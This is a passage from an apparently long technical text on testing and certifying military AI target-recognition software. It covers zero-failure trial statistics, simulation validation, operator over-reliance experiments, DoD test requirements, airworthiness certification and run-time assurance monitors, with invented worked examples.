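### How many trials without a failure

Testers who do want a failure rate need trials that represent normal use. They must first define a trial and a failure. Here a trial is one flight over a column of military vehicles, and a failure is a flight on which the software flags none of them.

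Let p be the probability of failure on each flight. The probability of success is 1 − p, so the probability of n successes in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is 1%, the probability of ten flights without a failure is 90%, so ten successes would prove little. The probability of 299 flights without a failure is just under 5%. If all 299 flights succeed, either p is below 1% or something unlikely has happened.

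To show with confidence C that the failure probability is below p, testers therefore need enough clean trials to make (1 − p)^n no greater than 1 − C. Taking logarithms gives

n ≥ ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p).

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

For small probabilities, showing with 95% confidence that the chance of failure per trial is below p takes about 3/p trials without a failure. A claim of less than one failure in a million flights would therefore need about three million failure-free flights. The 95% means that a machine with a failure probability at or above the limit would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that this particular machine has a 95% chance of being good enough.

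A test that allows no failures also rejects many good machines. Software that fails on one flight in a thousand is ten times better than the 1% limit, but it has only a 74% chance of completing 299 flights without a failure. Allowing one failure raises the number of flights from 299 to 473, but the same software then passes 92% of the time.

### What the formula assumes, and how war breaks it

The formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the outcome of one trial does not affect the chances in another. This condition may fail if testers count images instead of flights and collect 300 clean images on 30 flights, because images from one flight share the same light, camera and ground. In the extreme case, all ten images from a flight succeed or fail together, and the testers have 30 trials, which show only that the failure probability is below 9.5%. In war, outcomes are linked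 across the whole force because every drone carries the same software. A decoy that deceives one drone will probably deceive the others that day, so a commander who expects occasional, scattered failures may lose every detector at once.

The trials must also include the conditions of use in the right proportions. Suppose the service wants to extend the software's envelope from desert in daylight to woodland and dusk, and tests it on 1,000 military vehicles with these invented results:

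| Condition | Vehicles in test | Vehicles flagged | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desert, day | 700 | 679 | 97% |
| Desert, dusk | 150 | 138 | 92% |
| Woodland, day | 120 | 102 | 85% |
| Woodland, dusk | 30 | 6 | 20% |
| All | 1,000 | 925 | 92.5% |

The overall score of 92.5% is high because most of the test took place in the easiest condition. The scores of 72% for woodland and 80% for dusk are warnings, but neither shows that the software is nearly useless in woodland at dusk. Averages can hide a similar weakness when one of two cameras performs badly only in rain. If a campaign divided its flights equally among the four conditions, the software would flag 73.5% of vehicles. An enemy who discovered the weakness would move vehicles through the woods at dusk, and the figure would approach 20%.

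Testers should therefore set a minimum for each important condition as well as for the average. This takes many trials. Four terrains, three levels of light and two cameras make 24 combinations, and showing a failure probability below 5% in each would take 59 trials without a failure per combination, or 1,416 in total.

Finally, the system must stay the same throughout the trials. If the software fails on flight 150 and the developers correct it, they have a new system and, strictly speaking, must restart the count from zero. Wartime units also change the system when they fit replacement cameras, fly with scratched lenses or install urgent corrections. The Department of Defense expects continual retraining to make fixed test configurations "a thing of the past". The formula can still describe the version that flew, but applying the result to the next version needs a separate argument.

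### Getting by with fewer live trials

In a designed experiment, testers change several conditions at once according to a plan. Suppose they want to know how terrain, light, weather and altitude affect the distance at which the software detects a vehicle, and each condition has two settings. If they change one condition at a time, with eight flights in the basic conditions and eight for each change, they need 40 flights. If they instead fly once in each of the 16 combinations, they need only 16 flights and can still compare eight flights with eight for every condition. For example, eight of the 16 flights are over desert and eight over woodland, and the same 16 include eight by day and eight at dusk.

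To predict performance between the two altitudes they flew, however, testers have to assume that it changes gradually with altitude. The Department of Defense warns that machine learning often violates this assumption, so designed experiments tend to make the software look more predictable than it is. The department suggests using designed experiments to estimate average performance and an adversarial search to find the worst case.

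Coverage methods have a more modest aim, which is to make sure that important combinations occur at least once. The Department of Defense estimates that an autonomous system could easily encounter billions or trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, threats and other factors. Nobody can try them all, but many faults may need only two conditions to coincide. With four conditions at three settings each, there are 81 combinations, and these nine trials include every possible pair of settings:

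| Trial | Terrain | Light | Weather | Altitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Desert | Day | Clear | Low |
| 2 | Desert | Dusk | Haze | Medium |
| 3 | Desert | Night | Rain | High |
| 4 | Woodland | Day | Haze | High |
| 5 | Woodland | Dusk | Rain | Low |
| 6 | Woodland | Night | Clear | Medium |
| 7 | Town | Day | Rain | Medium |
| 8 | Town | Dusk | Clear | High |
| 9 | Town | Night | Haze | Low |

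Trial 5 would give testers a chance to discover the trouble with woodland at dusk. But they would miss a fault that needs woodland, dusk and haze together, since the nine trials include only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings. The software can also succeed in a single trial by luck, so testers can cover many combinations and still learn little about how often it fails in any of them.

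In sequential testing, testers use each result to decide what to do next. If they allow no failures, they can stop at the first one. A system with a true failure probability of 5% will first fail on flight 20 on average, so testers can reject a bad system early, though a good one still has to complete all 299 flights. They have to fix the stopping rules in advance. Suppose a team plans 299 flights, has one failure, and only then decides to continue to 473 and allow that failure. Either test alone would pass a system with a failure probability of exactly 1% about 5% of the time, but extending the test after a failure gives that system a second chance and raises its probability of passing to 7.6%.

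Bayesian methods let an analyst count earlier evidence. She states how probable she considers each possible failure rate, then revises these probabilities after each trial. If she starts by treating all failure rates as equally likely, she needs 298 live flights without a failure to be 95% sure that the rate is below 1%. If she also has 200 simulated flights without a failure and counts each as equal to a live one, she needs only 98 live flights. If she counts each simulated flight as a fifth of a live one, she needs 258.

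The saving thus depends on a judgement about how much evidence a simulated flight provides. If the simulation was so easy that its flights provide none, the 98 live flights show only that the failure rate is below about 3%. Seif and colleagues want testers to record how realistic each test was and to work out how results at different levels of realism relate. That is the right question, but their drone example illustrates the approach without showing that the combined evidence predicts performance in the field.

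Simulation appears to offer the largest saving, because a computer can run millions of flights, but a good simulation is expensive to build. According to the Department of Defense, testers risk missing important failures unless the simulation runs the system's actual software on its intended processors, and the government may have to buy the rights to do this. The simulated images must also contain whatever features the software relies on, including some that people would not notice. Autonomy testers call the remaining difference between the simulated and real worlds the "reality gap".

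To validate a simulation, testers repeat some live flights in it and compare the results. The Department of Defense advises them to compare the spread of results as well as the average. The number of these comparisons limits what testers can prove with the simulation. When a live flight fails, its simulated version either fails too or wrongly succeeds, so the probability of a live failure cannot exceed the simulated failure rate plus the probability of a wrong success. Millions of simulated flights can show that the simulated failure rate is tiny, but only live flights can reveal wrong successes. If testers compare 59 live flights with their simulated versions and find no wrong successes, they can say with 95% confidence that the probability of one is below 5%. To show in the same way that it is below 0.1%, they need 2,995 live flights, as many as they would need without a simulation.

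Testers can do better if they have good reasons, such as well-understood physics, to trust the simulation between the points they have checked. Those reasons are often missing with machine learning, and the simulation is then most useful for finding faults and choosing which live flights to make. A project that cannot afford thousands of flights has to claim less, either by accepting a higher failure probability or by restricting the software to thoroughly tested conditions.

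## Testing operators and machine together

The weakest evidence in the draft assurance case concerned the operators, who had only taken an exam without the software. To get better evidence, testers have to let operators judge real flags from the software and count what operator and software together get right and wrong. Suppose three operators judge the same 180 flags, 90 of them on military vehicles and 90 on other objects. A careful operator accepts 95% of the true flags and 20% of the false ones. An over-reliant operator accepts 99% of the true flags and 80% of the false ones, while an under-reliant operator accepts 50% and 10%.

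| Operator | Military vehicles confirmed | Other objects confirmed | Share of confirmations that are right | Correct decisions out of 180 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 85.5 | 18 | 82.6% | 157.5 |
| Over-reliant | 89.1 | 72 | 55.3% | 107.1 |
| Under-reliant | 45 | 9 | 83.3% | 126 |

The software's score is the same with all three operators, so testing the software alone could not distinguish them. A single score for the team can also mislead. The over-reliant operator finds the most vehicles and the under-reliant operator has the highest share of correct confirmations, yet both make far more mistakes than the careful operator. Even the careful operator fails the draft case, which allows the team to confirm at most 12 other objects.

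Psychologists distinguish between an operator's ability to tell true flags from false ones and her general readiness to accept flags. A common measure of this ability, d′, converts the acceptance rates for true and false flags into positions on a normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle, and takes the difference. The careful operator's rates of 95% and 20% lie at 1.64 and −0.84, so her d′ is about 2.5. The over-reliant operator scores about 1.5 and the under-reliant one about 1.3. These two are almost equally poor at telling true flags from false ones and differ mainly in how readily they accept flags. Either needs better information, more time or better training to match the careful operator.

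Which of these two operators does less harm depends on the mission. The over-reliant operator finds 44 more vehicles than the under-reliant one and wrongly confirms 63 more objects. She is the better choice if missing a vehicle does more than about 1.4 times as much harm as a false confirmation. That is plausible when a confirmation only sends a drone to take another look, but it would be very hard to defend if confirmations led directly to strikes.

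### Designing the trial

Participants should come from the units that will use the software and should have only the training that the service plans to give everyone. Engineers and enthusiasts are easier to recruit, but they know more about the software's faults than an ordinary operator will. Testers also need enough participants, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. If operators confirm 20% of false flags on average, each may confirm a fifth of them, or one operator in five may confirm them all and the others none. A better display might help in the first case, while the second calls for better selection or retraining. Ten participants are a small sample for telling these cases apart. Even if a quarter of all operators relied too much on the software, ten people chosen at random would include none of them about one time in eighteen.

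The trial has to run at a realistic pace, because the careful operator's results depend on her examining every flag. Suppose she has 30 minutes for the 180 flags, a glance takes three seconds and a proper check takes another twelve. Glancing at everything takes nine minutes, which leaves time to check 105 flags. If she picks those at random and accepts the other 75, she confirms about 87 vehicles and 48 other objects, up from 18 other objects when she checked every flag, although her skill and her trust in the software have not changed. A trial that allowed her an hour would not have shown this effect. The trial should also include other demands on her attention, such as radio traffic and a second screen, and cover the last hours of a night shift.

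Testers then plant machine errors, so that they know when the operator should disagree. The software's own mistakes from developmental testing are the best source, because invented ones may be too easy to spot. Choosing how many to plant is harder, because an operator who finds that half the flags are wrong will expect errors. If a better version of the software made one false flag in 50, a session of 180 flags would contain only three or four, and adding more would make the operator suspicious. Testers can run a long session at the natural error rate to see whether operators stay alert, and a separate session with many errors to measure how well operators recognise them. By the zero-failure rule, testers need at least 29 false flags, all rejected, to show that operators confirm fewer than 10% of them. In practice they need more, because judgements by the same person are not independent.

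Some of the planted errors should be omissions, such as a column of tanks that the machine doesn't flag. Testers should also include correct flags that look wrong, perhaps one on a tank under a tarpaulin. Otherwise an operator who rejects every flag that looks odd will score well.

The Patriot missile system shows what may happen without such trials. *Developing AI Trust* (Razin and Alexander, 2024) reports that testing before the 2003 invasion of Iraq included a few intercept tests against aircraft, tens of passes by live aircraft and hundreds of simulated flight paths. During the invasion, friendly aircraft flew tens of thousands of sorties, many with features absent from the tests. Patriot crews shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people. The crews had the time and means to examine the tracks and stop the engagements, but their instructors had trained them to trust the system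 rather than question it. A simulator session with planted false tracks could have exposed that habit without risk to anyone.

Each operator should also work without the software, on different but equally difficult images. Half the group should start with the software and half without it, so that practice does not favour either condition. An operator who accepted every flag would confirm 90 vehicles and 90 other objects, which is the result for the machine alone. Suppose that each of the three operators, working alone at the planned pace, would confirm 75 vehicles and 30 other objects. With the software, the careful operator confirms more vehicles and fewer other objects. The over-reliant operator confirms 14 more vehicles but also 42 more other objects. The under-reliant operator confirms 21 fewer other objects but misses 30 vehicles that she would have found without help.

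The comparison can also show whether operators neglect the unflagged parts of the picture. An operator working alone might find seven of the ten vehicles that the software misses. If she finds only two of them when the flags are on her screen, the flags are probably drawing her attention away from the rest of the picture.

Project teams that can still change the design should compare several divisions of labour. Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, simulated a vehicle crossing a minefield. A drone scanned the road ahead, a human or an AI classified it as clear or not clear, and one of them chose the route. The AI was fast but its performance varied greatly with the terrain, while the human was slower and steadier. In one arrangement, the human had to approve the AI's classifications. In another, the AI could overrule the human if it was more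 confident by a margin of 10%. Changing only the human's role changed the results significantly, and the results of mixed arrangements did not always lie between those of the human alone and the AI alone. Using a larger map with the same density of mines greatly changed how some arrangements compared with others.

The humans in that simulation were sets of rules. The simulated approver, for example, required less confidence from the AI after each correct decision and 20% more after the vehicle hit a mine. Singh and Szajnfarber therefore give a good reason to test different roles, but no evidence of how real operators would perform in them.

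### What the US Department of Defense requires

Since December 2024, DoD Manual 5000.101 (2024) has required operational testers in the US Department of Defense to include a strategy for evaluating human-machine teaming in every test plan for an AI-enabled or autonomous system. Testers must assess how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions across its operating envelope and when it leaves that envelope. They must also assess whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. They evaluate usability, instructions, response time, and how often the system performs its tasks correctly and how often it performs unintended ones. The department expects them to use quantitative cognitive and physiological assessments of operators, and simulation for rare or dangerous conditions.

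A trial that followed these requirements well would probably catch the over-reliant operator, because she fails to recognise unexpected behaviour when she accepts false flags. But the manual's list of human-machine measures leaves out a comparison with the unaided operator and separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice. It defines workload as the amount of work the system can handle, not the load on the person. It also includes "the existence of confidence between the user and the DoD system", without specifying that the confidence should match the system's performance. Testers who want these missing measures have to add them to their own plans.

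The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, so it suits the vehicle-recognition software. A larger problem is that it excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. It therefore does not cover a staff assistant built on a large language model, although people may find fluent written advice harder to check than a box drawn around a vehicle. The department plans to extend the manual when test procedures for these kinds of AI mature.

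The department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) offers a separate framework for testing human-systems integration, which means fitting a system to the people who use it. CDAO presents it as advice on what to consider in a test strategy. On the same web page, CDAO asks officials whether they have clear indicators for retiring a capability or for making trade-offs in favour of an AI-enabled one. They could hardly have such indicators without comparing the human-machine team with the existing method. The department's AI guidebook gives developmental testers similar advice, listing calibrated trust and human-machine teaming among the areas to test early to avoid costly rework.

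Nothing had replaced either the manual or the framework by July 2026. The department's list of manuals still showed 5000.101 with its original date and no changes, so the extension to generative AI had not been published. CDAO's page still offered its framework. The *Policies and Guides Change Log* from the Defense Acquisition University (DAU), which trains the department's buyers, listed no successor to the manual's parent instruction through April 2026.

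### Questionnaires, behaviour and mission results

The simplest way to find out whether operators trust a system is to ask them. Researchers have proposed more than 60 questionnaires for this, and Razin and Alexander warn that their quality varies widely. A single overall score can show whether an operator trusts the software, while a questionnaire with several scales can help to show why, for example because she thinks it competent or believes it follows the rules. Operators can answer short questionnaires during a pause in the task and long ones before or after it. Too many questions tire them and make their answers less reliable.

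Even a long questionnaire captures only what people know about their own attitudes. Razin and Alexander therefore recommend combining questionnaires with behavioural and physiological measures. Physiological measures need caution, however. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026) note in *CRiDiT* that a fast heartbeat reflects stress but not necessarily trust.

Researchers at a US Army laboratory found it hard to write a good questionnaire about soldiers' trust in AI. Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, considered the published questionnaires too general for weapons in battle, so they developed their own with advice from soldiers at West Point. Among other things, they asked respondents whether they would prefer an AI or a "battle buddy" for tasks such as covering fire. They then analysed the answers from three of their events using factor analysis,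 a statistical method that finds groups of questions people tend to answer alike, and found four groups. The first concerned following the mission plan and functioning properly, the second danger and negligence, and the third how the device compared with a soldier. The fourth made little sense, since positive questions about trust counted negatively in it. They concluded that this version may not be a clear measure of trust, partly because some items were confusing or combined two questions in one.

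Behavioural measures avoid these problems but have others. The acceptance rates for right and wrong advice are the most useful pair, provided testers report them separately. The overall acceptance rate is nearly useless by itself. The careful operator accepts 57.5% of all flags, but someone who accepted flags at random could have the same rate.

Testers can also record how often the operator checks the machine's output, for example by zooming in or opening a second image, which helps explain the operator's errors. An operator who confirms a flag the machine raised in error without looking closely may need more time or a warning, while one who looks closely and still confirms it needs a better picture or more practice. Checking has no value in itself, since an operator who inspects everything and corrects nothing only slows the work.

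For systems that act continuously, the time to override matters more. Suppose a drone begins to follow the wrong vehicle, and six of ten operators take back control after eight seconds on average while the other four never do. That average leaves out the four worst cases. Testers should first decide how soon an operator must override for it to be useful, perhaps within 15 seconds, and then report the share of operators who do so in that time.

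Mission results show whether operators' decisions to accept or reject the machine's output affect the mission. For the reconnaissance team, the results might be the number of useful drone flights and the number wasted on tractors. They also reveal compensating behaviour that a study of single decisions would miss, such as a commander who learns to ignore one operator's confirmations. But they are noisy and expensive to collect, because one exercise may provide only a few results and each depends on weather, opponents and luck. An unsafe team may also get a good result if the machine happens to make no serious errors that day, so testers need the acceptance rates to judge how the team would cope with errors that did not occur.

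### Whether trust should be a goal

Some people doubt that trust can be measured or is worth measuring. The argument for measuring performance and reliance, and no longer treating trust as a goal, starts from commanders' need to find vehicles without too many false alarms. An operator's trust can affect this only through what she does, and time pressure alone made the careful operator accept 75 flags unchecked. Razin and Alexander describe an even clearer case of reliance without trust. In experiments with simulated but believable emergencies, people followed robots they had already seen make mistakes, and some experiments suggest that people under stress will follow a robot even when they don't trust it.

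If trust is a goal, contractors can also be rewarded for the wrong improvements. Of the three operators, the over-reliant one would probably score the software highest on a trust questionnaire. A contractor who needed a better score could polish the display or add explanations that reassure users without informing them. Razin and Alexander, who defend measuring trust, point out that vendors have an interest in maximising trust.

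Measuring trust still has some uses. In a trial, operators use the software because someone has told them to, and a questionnaire may reveal that they will switch it off once they have a choice. Acceptance rates also don't show why operators accept or reject the software's flags. An operator may reject correct flags because she thinks the software is incompetent or because she fears blame for its mistakes, and the obvious way to find out is to ask her.

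Razin and Alexander also argue that failing to measure trust can have serious consequences, with the Patriot as their main example. But the Patriot crews responded wrongly to false tracks, and testers could have measured that response directly. It therefore seems best to base the pass mark on team performance and the two acceptance rates, and to use trust questionnaires for diagnosis. An operator who uses the software well would then pass even if she says she distrusts it, and one who confirms 80% of its false flags would fail even if she praises it.

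### Experiments on over-reliance and under-reliance

The largest relevant experiment is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), which involved 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and received advice from an AI or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. Task difficulty, participants' overconfidence and being told that the adviser was highly competent also affected the results.

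If soldiers follow the same curve, a short introductory course could do harm by moving recruits from unjustified suspicion of AI to unjustified acceptance. The study does not establish this, because it compared people who already differed in knowledge rather than teaching them. Its participants were also members of the public whose mistakes had no consequences. The results still suggest that testers should record how much each operator knows about AI, and that a trial with only specialists may underestimate over-reliance.

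The West Point experiment used a similar task with future officers. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens once people are used to a system, and neither imposed anything like the workload of a real operations room.

The Army programme came closer to real conditions. Mezzacappa and colleagues collected data from 114 soldiers, most of them infantry, at six events ranging from a tabletop wargame to live firing with a small armed drone and a four-legged robot carrying a weapon. During a three-week exercise, 11 members of a platoon answered questionnaires before and after training with an armed drone, then again after platoon-level missions and after company-level missions. Researchers followed the soldiers with cameras and put recorders on their uniforms. In a virtual version, 26 soldiers used simulated weapons while researchers measured their performance and their reliance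 on the equipment.

In one particularly well-designed live event, eighteen soldiers dropped training rounds from drones over static targets, in three groups whose drones differed in how well they performed. If soldiers calibrate their trust and reliance well, both should differ between such groups. The exercise ended when all three drones had broken, and because the armed robot malfunctioned, only four of its six users could zero the weapon and complete a round of practice. In 2025 the team was still analysing the data and had published no figures for reliance. It has therefore shown that researchers can collect such evidence during real exercises, but not yet how often soldiers rely too much or too little on these weapons.

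### Training and displays

Operators need to know where the software fails before they can decide which flags to check. Razin and Alexander want training to teach the operating envelope, start with small or low-risk tasks, and hand over functions one at a time. Gradual handover also helps because a failure in one function can reduce people's trust in unrelated ones, which psychologists call contagion. For the vehicle-recognition team, instructors might begin with daytime desert images, then add dusk, and show operators the worst mistakes in each condition. Razin and Alexander also cite research in which users never developed trust when a system's performance was below a threshold of between 70% and 85%, depending on the task. Operators may therefore reject software from the start if half its flags are false, even though a careful operator could use it well.

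A confidence display can help an operator spend limited time on the flags that need it. Suppose the software marks 100 of its 180 flags as high-confidence and the other 80 as low-confidence, and that 80 of the high-confidence flags and 10 of the low-confidence flags are right. The operator with 30 minutes can check 105 flags. If she checks all the high-confidence flags and rejects the others, she confirms 76 vehicles and 4 other objects. This result satisfies the draft assurance case, which she could not satisfy without the display, even with unlimited time.

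The result depends on two assumptions that testers would have to check. One is that the confidence marks remain accurate throughout the envelope. In woodland at dusk, the software might be just as confident but much less accurate. The other is that the operator judges high-confidence false flags as well as the rest, though the high-confidence ones are probably the tractors that look most like tanks. If she confirmed 60% of them, she would pass 12 other objects on and reach the limit.

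Razin and Alexander are sceptical that explanations will help operators notice such errors, though designers often expect them to. An explanation might highlight the part of the picture that led to the flag, such as a long shape resembling a gun barrel. They cite research in which users formed a general impression of whether to trust the AI instead of examining each explanation critically. The mere appearance of transparency could be enough to persuade users with little motivation to study the content. Explanations that oversimplify the software's reasoning can raise or lower trust, and too much explanation adds to operators' workload until they rely on the software because they cannot keep up. Razin and Alexander also report strong evidence that people who can predict how a system will change over time have better calibrated trust in its capability. An explanation that helps operators foresee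 errors is therefore more promising than one that justifies each flag afterwards.

Corrections may work better than explanations against over-reliance. Ding and colleagues built a chatbot that continuously estimated the user's trust and the machine's trustworthiness, and responded when the gap between them exceeded a threshold. They observed 15 sessions of hiring, financial and legal work. Their design prescribed explanations for users who trusted the machine too much, but corrections narrowed the gap in all six cases they observed. This evidence is weak because six cases are few and none was military. The machine's trustworthiness score was also based on an observer's judgements, so a smaller gap does not prove that users made better decisions.

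Ding and colleagues also found that their machine score started from a general benchmark instead of evidence about the specific task. A similar fault in the vehicle-recognition software would be dangerous. The software would display its overall detection rate of 92.5% while the drone flew over woodland at dusk, where the software finds one vehicle in five.

Another approach adjusts how much the machine may do. Maathuis and Cools (2025), in *Human-AI Teaming Co-Learning in Military Operations*, propose a model in which the AI's authority grows with the operator's trust and with shared awareness of the situation, and shrinks as the environment becomes more uncertain. They applied it to an invented attack on air defences in a coastal city, where a planner and an AI weigh the military advantage against harm to civilians. The rate at which authority changes is

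0.45 × trust + 0.35 × shared awareness − 0.25 × uncertainty.

With starting values of 0.40, 0.25 and 0.35, the last two terms cancel, so trust alone raises the AI's authority, at a rate of 0.18. The two team members learn from each other during the first half hour of the simulation. Trust then collapses faster than the oversight process can reduce the AI's authority, and the team withdraws it abruptly.

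All these numbers are assumptions, and nobody has tested the model on people. Because the model gives the software more authority as the operator's trust grows, an operator who trusts bad software too much will speed up the transfer of work to it. A safer rule would tie authority to the software's measured accuracy in the current conditions and use the operator's trust only as a reason to slow the transfer.

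### Long use

Operators change as they get used to a system, so a trial on their first day may not predict their behaviour after six months. Trust can grow with good experience, as fighter pilots' trust in automatic ground-collision avoidance did, and this is desirable when the system deserves it. But Razin and Alexander warn that users who trust a system can keep trusting it despite obviously untrustworthy behaviour, and can extend that trust to functions they have never seen. People who have stopped monitoring a machine may look exactly like people who have learned to use it efficiently, because both groups accept its flags quickly and do well as long as the flags are right.

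Planted errors are the best way to tell growing skill from complacency. Testers could insert the same number of equally difficult false flags in the first, fourth and twelfth weeks of an extended trial. If the operator decides faster but still confirms only 20% of the false flags, she has gained skill. If she confirms 20% at first and 40% later, she has become complacent. A questionnaire might show rising trust in both cases.

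The software may improve or deteriorate during the trial, so testers should keep one version throughout or include a group of new operators at each stage for comparison. Such a trial is expensive, and units may dislike false flags in their daily work. False flags should never appear in live operations, where an operator could pass one to a commander as real. Training sessions that use the same screens and workload are a reasonable compromise.

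### Operators as handlers

In *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, Wood (2026) proposes that soldiers work with opaque AI systems as handlers work with military dogs. A handler cannot see into a dog's mind, but after months of training together he can often sense when it is likely to misbehave. Wood argues that operators can similarly learn to trust an AI whose reasoning they cannot follow, and that familiarity matters more than transparency.

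Future operators would take part while the software is still learning. They would see its training data, its mistakes and the attempts to correct them, and would try to trick or break it themselves. Once the system is in service, the handler would decide whether conditions are suitable for using it and would have to halt a strike that seemed too dangerous to civilians. Afterwards he would help technicians investigate errors and have some say in any retraining. Wood thinks this also makes responsibility clear, because the handler answers for the AI as he would for a dog whose muzzle he had removed.

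Wood describes several ways the comparison between dogs and machines fails. Dogs make mistakes out of fear or excitement, while software errs because of bad data, programming faults or enemy jamming, so the warning signs are different. Many machines may also share one AI and make the same mistake at once. Soldiers may grow too fond of machines meant to be expendable, and Wood mentions a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot. To address this, Wood suggests pairing the handler with the program, which survives when a robot is lost.

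The proposal only partly solves the problem of retraining. A dog changes little from week to week, but an update can change an AI's behavior overnight and leave the handler with intuitions about the old version. Involving handlers in the retraining would help, but only if they had time to get to know the new version before using it. Armed forces would also have to replace handlers who leave or become casualties with people who never saw the original training. A handler can fairly answer for the AI's mistakes only if he has enough time and information to prevent them.

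The central claim is also uncertain. Wood acknowledges in a footnote that trust based on familiarity may not make behaviour predictable, that some technical knowledge is also necessary, and that owners cannot always predict their own pets' behaviour. His paper offers an argument and a sketch but no experiment. An operator's gut feeling about a flag may come from hundreds of remembered mistakes or from habit.

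Testers could settle much of this by planting errors. They could give one group of operators a week of ordinary instruction and have a second group spend the week trying to fool the software. Both groups would then judge the same flags at the planned pace, including some from conditions neither had seen. If the second group has a higher d′, familiarity with the software has taught them to tell true flags from false ones. If they merely accept more flags of both kinds, they have become fond of the software. Repeating the test after an update would show how much of what they learned still applied.

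## Certifying the system and authorising its use

Once testers have measured how the operator and the software perform together, officials have to decide whether to authorise the team's use. Suppose the vehicle-recognition software flies on a military drone, and the service later wants to choose targets from the vehicles the software flags. Different people decide whether the software may fly on the drone and whether the service may use it for targeting, and they rely on different evidence.

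| Decision | Who usually makes it | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Is the drone safe to fly? | An airworthiness authority | Design analyses, ground tests and flight tests |
| Is the weapon lawful? | Government lawyers | The weapon's design, intended use and test results |
| May the service develop it, and later field it? | Senior officials | Test plans, then test results, legal review and training |
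| Are these operators qualified? | The service's training organisation | Exams and simulator sessions |
| May this unit use it today? | The operational commander | The approved limits and the conditions on the day |

Certifying one aspect of a system does not certify the others. An airworthiness certificate means that a drone is unlikely to crash, but it does not cover whether the drone's software mistakes tractors for tanks.

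### Airworthiness as the mature model

Armed forces have certified aircraft for decades, and the procedure is well established:

1. The authority and the developer agree which criteria apply to the aircraft. US services draw them from a common handbook, MIL-HDBK-516, which covers structures, engines, flight controls, software and much else.
2. For each criterion, they agree how the developer will show compliance, for example by calculation, inspection or flight test.
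3. The developer produces the evidence.
4. Engineers from outside the programme check it against each criterion.
5. The authority certifies one configuration of the aircraft, with limits such as a maximum speed. If the aircraft fails to meet a criterion, a named official has to accept the risk or refuse it.

The people who certify an aircraft need to be independent of those who want it in service. After Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the Nimrod, the UK Ministry of Defence set up a separate Military Aviation Authority in 2010.

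Military programmes often use a civil software standard, DO-178C, whose rules get stricter as the consequences of a failure get worse. At the strictest level, developers trace every requirement to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. They also trace all the code back to requirements, and remove or justify any code that has none. Their tests must show that each condition in the code can change the outcome by itself. For the rule "if the landing gear is up and the aircraft is below 150 metres, sound a warning", testers need one case where both conditions hold and the warning sounds, and one case for each condition where only that condition fails and the warning stays silent.

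Aviation relies on this discipline because testing alone cannot establish that an aircraft is reliable enough. Designers of large airliners aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this by testing would take about three billion flight hours without such a failure.

In learned software, engineers cannot trace each requirement to the code that meets it. An engineer can write the requirement "flag military vehicles", but nobody writes the lines that recognise a gun barrel. Training instead sets millions of numbers, none of which corresponds to a requirement. Testers also learn very little from measuring how much of the code their tests exercise, because a typical neural network does nearly the same arithmetic on every image. A single image can therefore exercise almost all the code, whether the network's answer is right or wrong.

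The effects of a change are also harder to contain. An engineer who corrects the height in the landing-gear warning can work out which tests to repeat. Retraining the vehicle-recognition software on woodland images alters numbers throughout the network and may change how the software performs over desert.

Developers can keep part of the method by writing traceable requirements for the training data, the conventional code around the network and the measured performance of a frozen version. This is worth doing, but the inference from good data and test scores to a correct answer on a new image remains statistical.

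Airworthiness rules also focus more on the aircraft than on how people and software share the work. The unclear handovers in the uncrewed-aircraft case study were discovered only after the project had completed its mandatory airworthiness process.

### Run-time assurance

Engineers can use run-time assurance to limit the damage done by a complex controller they cannot verify. A simple, verified monitor tracks the controller and switches to a verified backup when the controller is about to break a safety limit.

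Suppose a learned controller flies a drone that must stay at least 50 metres above the ground. Ten times a second, the system goes through these steps:

1. The complex controller proposes a command.
2. The monitor reads the drone's height and rate of descent from trusted sensors.
3. The monitor works out how low the drone would go if the backup took over only at the next check.
4. If the answer is above 50 metres, the controller's command goes through.
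5. If not, the backup takes over at once, stops the descent and climbs.
6. The backup returns control only when the drone is well clear of the limit, perhaps at 120 metres, so that control does not flip back and forth.

The switching rule needs some arithmetic. Let v be the rate of descent, t the time between checks, r the time the backup takes to respond, a the upward acceleration it can produce and e the largest error in measured height. The drone needs a margin above the limit of

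v × t + v × r + v² / 2a + e.

If the drone descends at 20 metres per second, with checks every 0.1 seconds, a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 10 metres per second squared and an error of 5 metres, the margin is 2 + 10 + 20 + 5 = 37 metres. The backup must therefore take over at 87 metres. At half that rate of descent, it can wait until 66 metres. (This assumes that the descent does not steepen before the backup responds. A real monitor has to allow for the steepest descent possible in that time.)

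Developers still have to verify the sensors, the monitor, the switch and the backup, but these are small and conventional enough for the methods of DO-178C. They do not have to verify the learned controller for this one limit. They can also retrain it without reopening this part of the assurance case, provided the drone's flight dynamics stay the same.

The automatic ground-collision avoidance system on the F-16 fighter works in much the same way, except that the complex controller is the pilot, who may have lost consciousness. The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. It waits until almost the last moment because pilots would switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

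Run-time assurance suits collision avoidance because instruments can measure height, everyone agrees what "too low" means, and climbing is nearly always safe. Target identification has none of these advantages. To catch a wrong identification, the monitor would have to determine whether the object is a tank, and if a simple program could do that, the service could use it instead of the learned software.

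A second classifier, the obvious substitute, is neither simple nor verified. In the running example, the software wrongly flags 90 of 900 other objects. If a second classifier made unrelated mistakes and wrongly flagged 10% of those 90, requiring both to agree would leave nine false flags. If the two had learned from similar pictures, the second might wrongly flag half of the 90, leaving 45. Requiring agreement would also reduce the number of vehicles found, from 90 to 81 if the second classifier recognised 90% of those the first had flagged.

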